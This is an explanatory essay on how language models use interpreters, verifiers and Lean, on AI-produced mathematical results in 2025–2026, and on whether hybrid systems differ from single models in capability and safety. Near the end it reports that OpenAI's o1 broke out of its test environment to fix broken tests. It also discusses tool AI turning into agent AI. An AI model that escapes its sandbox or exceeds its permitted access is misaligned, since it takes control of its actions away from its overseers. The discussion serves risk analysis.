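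Astra followed chains of up to ten linked look-ups without an error. It solved 78% of chess puzzles, compared with 34% for GPT-5.5, but the sudoku score rose only from 25% to 31%. Performance depends on the amount of parallel computation as well as on depth. Appending the numbers from 1 to 500 to the question raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 points. Like the strings of dots that can replace a readable chain of thought, the numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the network more positions at which to compute.

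One pass can therefore hold far more than it could a year ago, but an interpreter can still run many more steps than a model can write out. A loop of a few lines can repeat a step ten million times. If a model wrote out each repetition in ten tokens, it could fit about 1,600 of them in a response of 16,384 tokens, the limit Lin and Xu used. Even a simple calculation can be too long for a model to write out.

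### What a tool adds within a token budget

Lin and Xu turn this comparison into two theorems. Some researchers think RLVR can only reweight answers the base model already gives, and Lin and Xu present tools as a way past that limit.

The first theorem concerns a problem whose solution includes the output of a random oracle, an imaginary box that returns an unpredictable string of *m* bits for each input. A model with access to the box can look up the string. The same model without access has to guess it, so its probability of writing the full solution *y* is

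*q*(*y*) = 2⁻ᵐ *p*(*y*),

where *p*(*y*) is the probability with the box. With 256 bits, the factor is about 10⁻⁷⁷, so the solution is practically out of reach without the tool.

The proof is correct, but it has little bearing on Python. A random oracle's outputs follow no rule, so no program can compute them. Lin and Xu say the oracle idealises real hash functions, but those have published algorithms that a model could in principle work through without running code. The theorem describes a tool that has information the model lacks, such as a search engine or a private database.

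The second theorem is closer to practice. Lin and Xu call a strategy feasible within a budget of *B* tokens if the model can carry it out in at most *B* tokens, counting the prompt and everything that passes to and from the tool. They assume that writing an algorithm as code takes a fixed number of tokens, whereas carrying it out in words takes more as the problem grows. So for any budget, the algorithm stops being feasible in words once the problem is large enough, but remains feasible in code.

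The assumption that a tool call has a fixed length holds only if the problem has a short description or the data are already in a file. Lin and Xu give the example of a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns. The call that solves it is one line long, but the model would have to write a million numbers if it needed to type in the coefficients. The theorem also compares ways of carrying out the same algorithm, so it doesn't rule out a different method that takes few words. For example, a model can count the multiples of 7 up to 10 million by dividing 10 million by 7 and rounding down. Tools therefore matter most when no such shortcut exists or the model doesn't find it.

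The experiments compared Qwen3-8B, trained to use Python, with a text-only version on two years of AIME problems and 512 difficult olympiad-style problems.

| | Solved on first attempt (%): with Python / text only | Solved within 256 attempts (%): with Python / text only |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3 / 63.3 | 96.7 / 90.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 68.4 / 51.8 | 96.7 / 86.7 |
| 512 olympiad-style problems | 51.3 / 35.9 | 82.0 / 68.4 |

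The advantage at 256 attempts is notable because ordinary RLVR often lowers the score at that many attempts. On the AIME the advantage is only two or three problems a year, but on the larger set 15.4% of the problems were solved only with Python, and just 1.8% only without it. The model with Python even led by about nine points on the problems least suited to computation. However, the text-only model appears to be Qwen3-8B without the additional reinforcement learning, so the gap may reflect both the tool and the training. Lin and Xu do not report how the trained model does with the interpreter switched off, which would help show how much of the improvement is in the weights.

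One of their examples shows how the model and the interpreter divide the work. The problem concerns polygons inscribed in a circle of radius *a* + *b*, with *m* sides of length *a* and *n* sides of length *b*, where *a* and *b* differ. It asks for how many pairs (*m*, *n*), with both numbers at most 100, such a polygon exists. The model reasoned in words that, with *x* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), the sides must satisfy

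*m* arcsin(*x*/2) + *n* arcsin((1 − *x*)/2) = π.

It then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs, and the interpreter printed 940. The program looked for solutions by checking whether the difference between the two sides of the equation had opposite signs at the two ends of an interval. This test misses any pair with two solutions in the same interval, because the sign changes twice and is the same at both ends. The interpreter ran the program as written, so only the model's reasoning could ensure that the program was right.

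### Networks that predict what code does

Meta has tried to put the interpreter into the weights. *CWM* (2025) presents the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model trained partly on records of Python code running. Meta traced more than 120 million functions. Each record gives the local variables, the line that runs next, and the variables' values afterwards. If a function receives *x* = 3 and the next line is "y = x + 1", the model learns to predict that *y* becomes 4. The model is trained directly to predict the interpreter's output, which the loss leaves out in tool-integrated reasoning.

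The resulting model predicts the output of short programs well. Meta reports that it is right 94.3% of the time on CruxEval, a set of short Python functions. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) reports 85.0% on the same benchmark and 91.4% on HumanEval when the model wrote out the full record of execution. The lower CruxEval figure may be due to different prompting.

Many of the errors involve strings, which made up 46% of the correct outputs in CruxEval but 73% of the wrong predictions, not counting those that ran out of tokens. Rahmani attributes this to tokenisation, because the same characters can become different tokens in different contexts. The separator "-." is a single token on its own, but that token does not appear when the model reads "a-.-.b", so the model has trouble finding where to split the string.

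Rahmani also tested nested simple functions. With non-string types such as numbers and lists, the model got all 70 examples right at a depth of five. With string functions, accuracy fell from 75% at a depth of two to 25% at a depth of five. The model handled individual string functions correctly 95.3% of the time, so if errors were independent, accuracy at a depth of five would be about 79%. Errors must make later steps harder, or the intermediate strings must be more difficult than typical inputs.

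A second reason to keep the interpreter is that a model's errors accumulate over long programs. In another test, each line of a program rearranged the values of five variables, and the model had to report the final values after up to 128 lines. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, mostly because it miscopied the next line before predicting its effect. When Rahmani supplied the correct line each time, the model still had the right values after 128 lines in 90% of cases, which is an accuracy of about 99.92% per line. At that rate, it would get through 10,000 lines without an error less than 0.1% of the time, while an ordinary interpreter would run them all correctly.

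A model with an interpreter trained into its weights still needs tokens to run a program, because it writes down the variables after every line. On HumanEval, 4.1% of its attempts reached the limit of about 8,000 tokens before the program had finished.

A network that predicts execution could still do things an interpreter can't. Meta suggests using it to trace code that won't run, or to work backwards from a desired state to an input that produces it. So far, Meta combines prediction with real execution. In one example, the model writes a solution to a programming problem, predicts what the program should output, and compares the prediction with the actual result. Meta also trained the model further with reinforcement learning in programming environments that check its work.

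### Information from outside

Meta's records of execution leave out global variables and effects outside the program, such as changes to files. This points to a third reason to keep tools, which would remain even if models' predictions improved. A model's weights contain information from its training, while a code base can change several times a day. If a colleague renamed a function this morning, the model can find out only by reading the file or seeing an error message.

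The code alone may not be enough to predict what will happen when it runs. Even a perfect simulator of Python would still need information about the software installed on the machine. Meta prepared more than 35,000 environments for running software projects, each configured for a particular version of the code. When it tried earlier versions of the same projects in these environments, some could fail to run because they needed different supporting software.

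Developers can put files and version numbers in the prompt, and the model can then reason about them without calling a tool. But some program or person has to collect the information first, and it goes out of date once the model starts changing files.

### Outside checks on reasoning steps

Reasoning models already check much of their own work, so outside checks might be redundant for problems that can be solved in text. Bhat, Chanda and colleagues (2026) tested this on open models of 30 and 32 billion parameters in *interwhen*. Their system checks the reasoning while the model is writing it, whereas LLM-Modulo, an earlier design by group member Kambhampati, checked finished plans.

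Every few paragraphs, the system copies the text so far and asks the model to state its current position, such as the moves it has made in a maze, in a fixed format. An outside program checks this statement while the model carries on with the original text. If the program finds no error, the model continues uninterrupted. If it finds one, the system deletes everything after the point where it made the copy, inserts a description of the error, and lets the model continue from there. If the program finds another error after five corrections, the system answers "No solution".

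The table gives results for Qwen3-30B. In the last column, the model answered four times and counted as successful if any answer was right, which takes about four times as many tokens.

| | No outside check (%) | Step checks (%) | Tokens with step checks (no check = 100) | Any of four answers right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 95.0 | 97.2 | 62 | 99.5 |
| Counting turns in a maze | 88.5 | 98.6 | 133 | 91.2 |
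| Positions on a map | 74.7 | 87.5 | 153 | 81.6 |
| Hardest logic-grid puzzles | 79.2 | 89.6 | 103 | 97.4 |
| Writing programs in Lean | 56.1 | 71.6 | 134 | 74.6 |

Outside checks helped on every task, and in the Game of 24 they also saved tokens, because the model can stop once the program confirms that an expression equals 24. Without the program, it often continues after finding the answer. The model was a poor substitute for these programs. On the hardest logic puzzles, it scored 70.3% when it had to choose among four of its own answers, compared with 79.2% when it gave a single answer.

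Step checks beat sampling four answers with perfect selection only in the maze and map tasks, where a correct final answer can hide wrong steps. The maze question asks only for a number of turns, but the program can detect every move through a wall. In the other tasks, the program applied the same test to partial solutions as to finished ones, and sampling several complete answers worked better. The benefit also depended on the model. For QwQ-32B, step checks raised the maze score only from 85.8% to 87.8%, while at least one of four sampled answers was right 94.7% of the time.

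The external checker receives only what the model outputs about its reasoning, so it can miss an error that the output omits. In the Lean task, it tested only whether the code compiled, so many of the programs it accepted were still wrong. Larger models may also gain less from a checker because they make fewer mistakes.

### Checkers that models write

People usually write the programs that check a model's work, so outside checking is limited to tasks for which someone has written a checker. Models can now write some of these programs themselves. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes WorldCoder, an agent that writes a simulator of its surroundings in Python and revises it as it learns more. Unlike Meta's model, which makes its predictions itself, WorldCoder predicts by running a program that people can read and correct.

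Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, did something similar for checkers. They gave a language model examples of another model's answers, labelled right or wrong, and asked it to write a few short Python functions that could tell the two apart. The system then showed the model which wrong answers its functions had accepted and which right ones they had rejected, and asked for revisions. After 20 rounds it kept the best set, which contained one to six functions.

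The first drafts of the checkers were often useless. On AIME problems, those from three of the five models scored 38.8 on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both kinds of wrong verdict. A program that rejected every answer would get the same score. GPT-4.1, whose answers were being checked, solved 36.7% of the problems, so such a program would score 77.6 for recognising wrong answers and 0 for recognising right ones, an average of 38.8. After the revisions, GPT-5.4's checkers reached 80.1. On a test of calling functions in the right order and with the right inputs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 55.6 to 96.4.

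These scores are probably optimistic, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report the best run on the same labelled answers that guided the revisions. They also tried the checkers on answers to the same problems from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Some still worked well, but the score for GPT-5.4's function-call checkers fell from 85.1 to 49.7, no better than its first draft. These programs give the same verdict every time they see an answer, but they look for signs that it is right, such as agreement between its parts, so they can be wrong in the same way as a learned verifier.

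Even so, GPT-4.1 did better when it could call the best of these checkers before answering. Its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on IFBench, where a program can easily test whether an answer follows the instructions. On the AIME, where answers are much harder to check, its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 43.3%, or four more problems solved if the test used all 60 from the two years.

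## What did AI mathematics move inside the model, and what stayed outside?

In mathematics, developers at first used an outside checker in every attempt, but later they often ran it after the model had found a proof. The first AI system to reach medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in 2024, could write proofs only in Lean. A year later, language models scored higher with proofs in ordinary prose. In 2026, language models settled research problems, and most of the complete Lean proofs of those results came afterwards.

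### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to proofs. A Lean proof starts from a goal, the statement to be proved, and proceeds by short commands called tactics. Lean carries out each tactic and returns the goals that remain, or an error if the tactic doesn't apply. Like the rules of Go, Lean therefore determines where each move leads and whether the attempt has succeeded.

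To prove that the sum of two even numbers, 2*k* and 2*m*, is even, the model has to supply a whole number whose double is the sum. If it supplies *k* + *m*, Lean returns the goal 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*), and one more tactic finishes the proof. If it supplies *km*, Lean accepts that step too and returns 2*k* + 2*m* = 2*km*, which is false for most numbers. Lean doesn't flag the dead end, so AlphaProof relies on a network and a search, as AlphaZero does, and trains on the proofs that Lean accepted.

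Few problems existed in Lean, and translating them by hand is slow. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini translated about a million problems, and that training used some 80 million formal statements. A mistranslation does little harm in training, because the result is still a statement to prove or disprove, and Lean checks the proof against that statement. In a contest, a mistranslation would mean solving the wrong problem, so people translated the 2024 Olympiad problems by hand.

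On the hardest problems, a model can fail every attempt, leaving the verifier nothing to select. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with test-time reinforcement learning. The system generates many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and trains on them along with the original. Training on the easier variants can eventually enable the system to solve the original problem.

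AlphaProof solved three of the six problems in 2024. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate geometry program, solved a fourth, bringing the combined score to 28 points out of 42, which Google DeepMind (2024) described as silver-medal level. One problem took minutes and others took up to three days, while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Researchers measured how well AlphaZero played with its search switched off, but nobody could have measured how well AlphaProof did without Lean, because its network chose each tactic from the goals that Lean had just returned.

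### Gold medals in ordinary language

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 points at that year's Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both models solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit, reading the problems and writing their proofs in English. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. OpenAI said its model had used no tools.

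Lean was therefore no longer necessary for finding proofs at this level, though systems that used it still did well. Aristotle, Harmonic's system combining a trained proof-search model with MCTS and informal reasoning, also reached gold-medal level in 2025, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). On the 2025 Putnam competition, two Lean-based systems solved all 12 problems. A third, Seed-Prover 1.5, solved 11. Its developers had trained the model to call Lean.

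Google and OpenAI disclosed little about how they trained their English-language models. Google said it used new reinforcement learning techniques on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data, and gave the model a collection of good solutions and some general hints. OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation when answering. Neither explained what graded the proofs during training. Google already had AlphaProof, so its theorem-proving data could have included proofs that Lean had checked. But DeepSeekMath-V2 reached the same level of performance with a learned verifier for English proofs, so a formal checker isn't required.

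### Research results in 2026

An early research result came in May 2026, when a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI said it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or built a system around it to search through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the proof.

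In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published that August, OpenAI described a sequence that became common, in which the model generated the mathematical arguments and staff then helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs in Lean.

The clearest timings come from the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's proof constructs a vortex whose speed grows without bound in a finite time, although the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and staff passed them the most useful ideas from other groups. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agent started. GPT-6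 Astra, a less capable model than the one that found the proof, then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

Most of the results that OpenAI released on October 6 needed far less organisation. They typically came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI put the average computation at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company published Lean versions of many proofs and promised to add others as it obtained them, so the search had ended without a complete Lean proof for at least those others.

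Two results from later that month had Lean versions within days. The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, limits how strongly a wave can focus on average over time, even though it may focus strongly at one instant. An OpenAI model proved the conjecture in every dimension on October 18, and the Lean version was ready the next day. The company announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

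The other result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the exponent must grow in proportion to *n*. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly. If the exponent were *n*/log₂ *n*, for example, a million variables would give an exponent of about 50,000 instead of a million. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the published result has a Lean proof.

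OpenAI independently refuted the same hypothesis. It also announced a proof that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. Yang (2026) reported on the Chinese news site DoNews that Lean had verified the results in mathematics and computer science, while experts including a Nobel laureate were reviewing the physics result.

In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted the central theorem, which needs only one such space. The six accompanying papers argue for further results, including that infinitely many such spaces exist.

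| Result | Lean during the search | Complete Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 2024 Olympiad | at every step | produced by the search |
| Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 2025 Olympiad | no | none |
| OpenAI's ten results, August 2026 | not disclosed | afterwards |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | not disclosed; agents could run code | 17 hours after the proof |
| OpenAI's October 6 release | not disclosed | for some results, with more to follow |
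| 3-SAT, Anthropic, October 2026 | not disclosed | by publication, about ten days later |
| Local smoothing, October 2026 | not disclosed | one day after the proof |
| Four-dimensional Poincaré, December 2026 | not disclosed | central theorem only |

The repeated "not disclosed" limits what these dates can prove. An agent that can run code could use Lean to test a single doubtful step without anyone outside the company knowing. The dates show only that the complete formal proof was produced separately and later, whereas AlphaProof could not have produced a proof without a formal one.

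### Who certifies the result?

Models now also do much of the work of certifying proofs. Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write what Anthropic calls the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, so Claude was turning an argument people had already found into a form Lean could check.

Lean's own check and the judgement that the formal statement expresses the intended problem both remain outside the model. On the second, Anthropic's 3-SAT paper, as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), describes the Lean proof as "written by AI models and reviewed by other instances of the same models". AI models also compared the Lean proof with the printed one. Novaknown's headline overstates the problem, because Lean checked the steps and shares none of Claude's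 weights. But if copies of Claude misread the formal statement in the same way, Lean could not detect the error.

Outsiders can check a theorem's statement without following the whole proof. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider did this for OpenAI's Lean theorem and found that it correctly states the intended result. Its speed guarantee is weaker than the one in the paper's main theorem, but the bound is still subexponential, which is enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH).

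Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough to show the improvement. Only a proof can therefore establish whether the theorem is true, because running the program, the usual way of checking code, would provide no evidence.

A model's own checks can still help before outside checking begins. After Claude found a new result about the Riemann zeta function, it had subagents review the proofs, look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. It also downloaded 54 papers to see whether the result was already known, and recommended that a number theorist examine it. Two Anthropic mathematicians did so, while Claude worked with another employee to write a Lean version, which passed comparator, a standard tool for validating Lean proofs.

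### Proofs about software

In software, the certificate can be the whole purpose of the work. Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October 2026 that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Experts spent years on earlier projects of this kind, including 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system.

A proof of this kind covers every input its statement describes, not just those someone thought to include in a test suite. For one library for RISC-V chips, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They do not cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it had found, because no correct proof can show that faulty code is safe.

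Claude presumably ran the proof checker many times while writing, because errors in formal proofs are hard to find by reading. It probably still relied on the checker to find proofs as well as to certify them. A user who doesn't trust Claude can run the checker again, but still has to read the theorem statements to know what was proved.

### Failed attempts and undisclosed training

When OpenAI released its ten results in August, it put the cost at under $2,000 per problem, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. The October 6 release was more informative. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 results from about 4,000 problems posed, a rate of about 9%. Counting only the 63% that OpenAI classed as full solutions lowers the rate to about 6%. An earlier announcement had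 given a success rate of 45%, so the rate evidently depends heavily on which problems are tested.

Even these numbers don't show how often the model thought it had a proof and was wrong, and the published collection could look the same whether that was rare or common. Suppose it had claimed success on 400 problems and 372 of the claims held up. It would then have been right 93% of the time, and outside checking would have removed only 28 mistakes. If it had claimed success on 3,000, it would have been right about 12% of the time, and most of the selection would have happened outside the model.

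Lean can't have selected all the results, because only 42% of them came with a complete Lean certificate. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Even if all 17 were among the roughly 216 results without a full certificate, that is only about 8% of them. This is encouraging, but four days is too short for experts to read most of the papers. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". When OpenAI earlier tried ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof, *Our First Proof submissions* acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

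Failures are also hard to count in the Navier–Stokes effort. OpenAI started agents on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and used about 300 billion output tokens, about 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. But OpenAI moved agents away from the other problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising, so the lack of solutions to those problems is not a fair measure of what the system could do.

Even less is public about the checking used in training. OpenAI disclosed that it had been training the Navier–Stokes model since August 28, but not what scored the model's proofs. If Lean scored them and the model later finds proofs without Lean, part of Lean's work has moved into the weights. If the scores came from a learned grader of English proofs, the model may have become just as good at finding proofs without ever learning from Lean.

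## Does internalisation remove the difference between a hybrid system and a single model?

Some people accept that agents built on language models do well at certain tasks but doubt that such agents will become dangerous. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A language model on its own can't plan reliably and has no model of how the world responds to actions.
2. Outside components such as verifiers, simulators and planners supply what the model lacks.
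3. These components exist only for narrow domains with formal rules.
4. Therefore neither the model nor the hybrid system is a dangerous general agent.

The argument also assumes that an agent has to plan well in many domains to be dangerous.

### Who holds which part

In the paper that introduced LLM-Modulo, Kambhampati and colleagues wrote that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". A profile of Kambhampati in the magazine Shaastra attributes this weakness to the lack of an internal world model. Outside components take work to build, and using a simulator as the verifier does not avoid that work, because "someone has to write that simulator too".

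But Kambhampati doesn't think hybrids have to stay narrow. Conventional planners accept only problems written in a restricted formal language, while LLM-Modulo accepts any problem for which someone can supply critics. Language models can help write these critics. In a travel-planning test, a language model listed the kinds of critic the task needed, with light human supervision, and wrote working code for several of them.

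He also does not conclude that agents are safe. The same paper warns that "acting without the ability to plan is surely a recipe for unpleasant consequences". In the podcast episode *Reasoning Models and Planning*, he treats agent safety and existential risk as separate questions.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has advocated for decades for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic programs such as computer code. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus point out that large models still struggle with reliable symbolic reasoning. Marcus sees hybrids as the starting point for trustworthy AI, so he would reject the claim that they only work in narrow domains.

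By Marcus's account, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, came to agree with him that pure language models are not an adequate route to general intelligence. But Scientific American quotes LeCun as calling neurosymbolic approaches, which Marcus favours, "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. If LeCun is right, a network has to learn its world model, and attaching a program will not help. Kambhampati thinks that learning world models from video alone is the wrong approach.

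### Can a model plan with nothing attached?

The best models of 2026 can plan on their own. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its tools switched off, outperformed the best conventional planner. The evidence that such models have world models is weaker, because the language-model planners that Emami and colleagues studied produced near-perfect plans with an incomplete internal model of the blocks.

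Even if outside components supply the missing ability, they may do so only during training and be absent afterwards. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) points out that DeepSeek deployed R1 without a verifier, although verifiers had scored its answers in training. The paper describes training as compiling the verifier's signal into the generator, which is a good reason to doubt that the verifier is still needed once training ends.

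AlphaGo Zero's network, playing Go without search, roughly matched a complete hybrid system from two years earlier, but it was still far weaker than the same network with search. So a single model can catch up with an older hybrid system and still be weaker than a current one.

Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, counts training on the output of symbolic programs as a departure from pure neural-network learning. By that standard, R1 owes part of its ability to symbolic AI even when it runs alone. This fairly describes where the ability came from, but the sceptical argument depends on which components must be present when the system acts.

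### Does every domain need its own checker?

The claim about narrow domains still applies to training. A trained model may not need a verifier when it answers, but something must still judge its outputs during training. Kambhampati and colleagues note that most of the documented gains of reasoning models are on tasks with formal verifiers.

A model could become competent in a domain that has no checker if skills carried over from other domains or if its own judgement were good enough to train on. Both happen to a limited extent, but Belcamino and colleagues' small planner failed every attempt in new domains, and models that graded themselves during training often became too lenient.

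A narrow domain can still be dangerous. Programs can check a great deal of software automatically, and much of the economy runs on software. Success at breaking into a computer is also easy to check, because the intruder either gains access or doesn't. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, reports that OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. That incident doesn't show general planning ability, but an agent skilled only with computers could do serious damage.

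### What the system can do

People distinguish hybrid systems from single models to judge what a system can do, what anyone can guarantee about its outputs, and whether removing a component would take that ability away. Internalisation affects each of these differently.

Whether a system is a hybrid or a single model has become a poor guide to what it can do. In an article published by the data company Appen, the computer scientist Dan Roth treats planning as a capability of the complete system, which can pass parts of a problem to specialised solvers. Different designs can also reach similar results. Valmeekam and colleagues tested two on a set of calendar-scheduling problems. The reasoning model o1-mini, working alone, solved 94% for $2.70, while GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper ordinary model, solved 97% for $2.48 when it worked in a loop with a verifier.

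Marcus argues that the success of tools vindicates hybrids. He notes that xAI's Grok 4 did much better with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. He also cites the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Researchers at Apple found that reasoning models that had to write out every move broke down at about eight discs. Another group found that models did far better when they could write code. Marcus later cited the Apple result again in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* as further support for hybrids.

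The Hanoi example shows what the tool contributes. To move *n* discs, the player moves *n* − 1 of them to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the *n* − 1 back on top. The number of moves is therefore

*T*(*n*) = 2*T*(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1,

or 255 for eight discs and more than a million for 20. A program that does this takes only a few lines, but the model has to know the method to write them. The interpreter then carries out the moves without error. The tool supplies the execution, while the plan comes from the weights.

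Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, calls Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, neurosymbolic because its leaked source code centres on a 3,167-line file of conventional rules with 486 branch points. This shows that the agent depends on ordinary software, but finding out how much of the planning that software does would require running the model without it.

Marcus was right that tools would help. He also took the Grok results as a sign that larger models were reaching a limit, but models have since improved a lot without tools. GPT-6 Astra's estimated time horizon for immediate answers is at least five times that of GPT-5.5, though outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from model size.

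In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) give a philosophical reason to judge systems by what they do. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information, and argue that a model can reason by imitating how people think aloud, without understanding the subject. They add that such reasoning is brittle, because the model lacks common sense and one wrong step can spoil the result. They also worry that a model that forms plans for the real world could pursue its task whatever the consequences, even without malice or a hidden agenda.

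Kambhampati would describe the same behaviour as approximate retrieval. If he is right, the model should fail sooner on unfamiliar problems than the other view implies. But a plan that has already worked has the same consequences under either view.

### What anyone can guarantee

Internalisation does not give the model a verifier's guarantee. Valmeekam and colleagues describe reasoning models as "significantly better–but still fallible–generators" for hybrid systems. They tested this by putting o1-preview and o1-mini in a loop with an outside verifier for up to 15 rounds.

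| Task | o1-preview: alone / with verifier (%) | o1-mini: alone / with verifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, long plans | 23.6 / 98.2 | 0.9 / 10 |
| Sokoban | 12.7 / 43.6 | 10.9 / 12.7 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64 / 94 | 50 / 84 |
| Travel planning | 10 / 65 | 1.7 / 41.1 |
| Trips to ten cities | 4 / 15.5 | 1 / 3.5 |

On the 110 Blocksworld problems, o1-preview alone produced 26 valid plans, and the system had no way to identify the failures. With the verifier, it produced 108 valid plans, and the system could identify the two problems that remained unsolved. The price rose from about $52 to $139. o1-preview is old, and newer models would do better alone, but a higher success rate would still not show which of the plans were wrong.

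*VReAct* (2026) proposes making external checking a standard part of agent design. An agent would either return an answer accepted by named verifiers or explicitly abstain. The first layer of checks takes a few hundred lines of ordinary code and no extra model calls.

There may also be a middle ground between an outside verifier and an unchecked network. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings and build a symbolic version of it that a program can analyse. A proof about the symbolic version would apply to the real environment only as far as the learned model was accurate, so the proposal relies on measuring the model's error. The proposal is a research programme, and its supporting results cover separate parts of the problem.

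The lack of a guarantee is a good reason not to put a single model in charge of something where mistakes can't be undone, but a much weaker reason to think the model harmless. If an agent succeeds at a harmful task one time in four and can try ten times without penalty, it has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.75¹⁰), assuming the attempts are independent.

A guarantee also covers only what the verifier checks. VAL would accept a valid plan for a harmful goal as readily as one for stacking blocks. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues saw no obvious harm in verified planning "unless of course the plans are aimed at achieving malicious goals". Outside verifiers make a system more reliable, which also makes it more dangerous when someone uses it to cause harm.

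### What removing a component takes away

In a hybrid system, someone who controls a component can withdraw part of the system's ability by switching that component off. AlphaProof could not have worked without Lean, and in the table above, o1-preview loses three-quarters of its Blocksworld score without the verifier. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no outside component to switch off in the planning tests. To withdraw an ability that is in the weights, a developer has to retrain the model or stop people from using it, and neither is possible once others have copies.

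The table also shows that the lost ability depended on the generator as well as the verifier. The same kind of verifier raised o1-mini's Blocksworld score only to 10%, because o1-mini seldom proposed a valid plan. On four of the five tasks, the stronger model gained more from the verifier than the weaker one. A better generator can therefore make a verifier more valuable at first, but the benefit must eventually shrink because a model that is nearly always right leaves little to correct. In the 2026 tests by Bhat and colleagues, removing the step checks lowered Qwen3-30B's scores by between 2 and 16 points.

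Removing the verifier can also do more damage than these comparisons suggest, because an agent designed around a verifier may do worse without it than a simpler agent that never had one. When *VReAct* added a stage that splits a task into parts but left out the verifier meant to check the split, the system became markedly worse.

A model needs no outside program to write reasoning text, but the company running it can limit the text's length. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when its length limit doubled, so a strict limit would probably remove some of a model's ability without changing its weights. This would affect only people who use the model through that company.

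### From tools to agents

A sceptic could accept that models plan well but reply that planning is not acting. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed this idea between 2011 and 2013 and called it tool AI. A tool works out which action would score best and displays the result, as Google Maps does with routes, while an agent also carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate the two steps, so people could have very capable AI that only gives advice.

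Gwern replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push people to remove the separation. If human review takes a share *h* of a process's time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. If a trading program spends half its time waiting for a person, a better algorithm can at most double its speed. The owner therefore gains more by removing the person as the AI improves.

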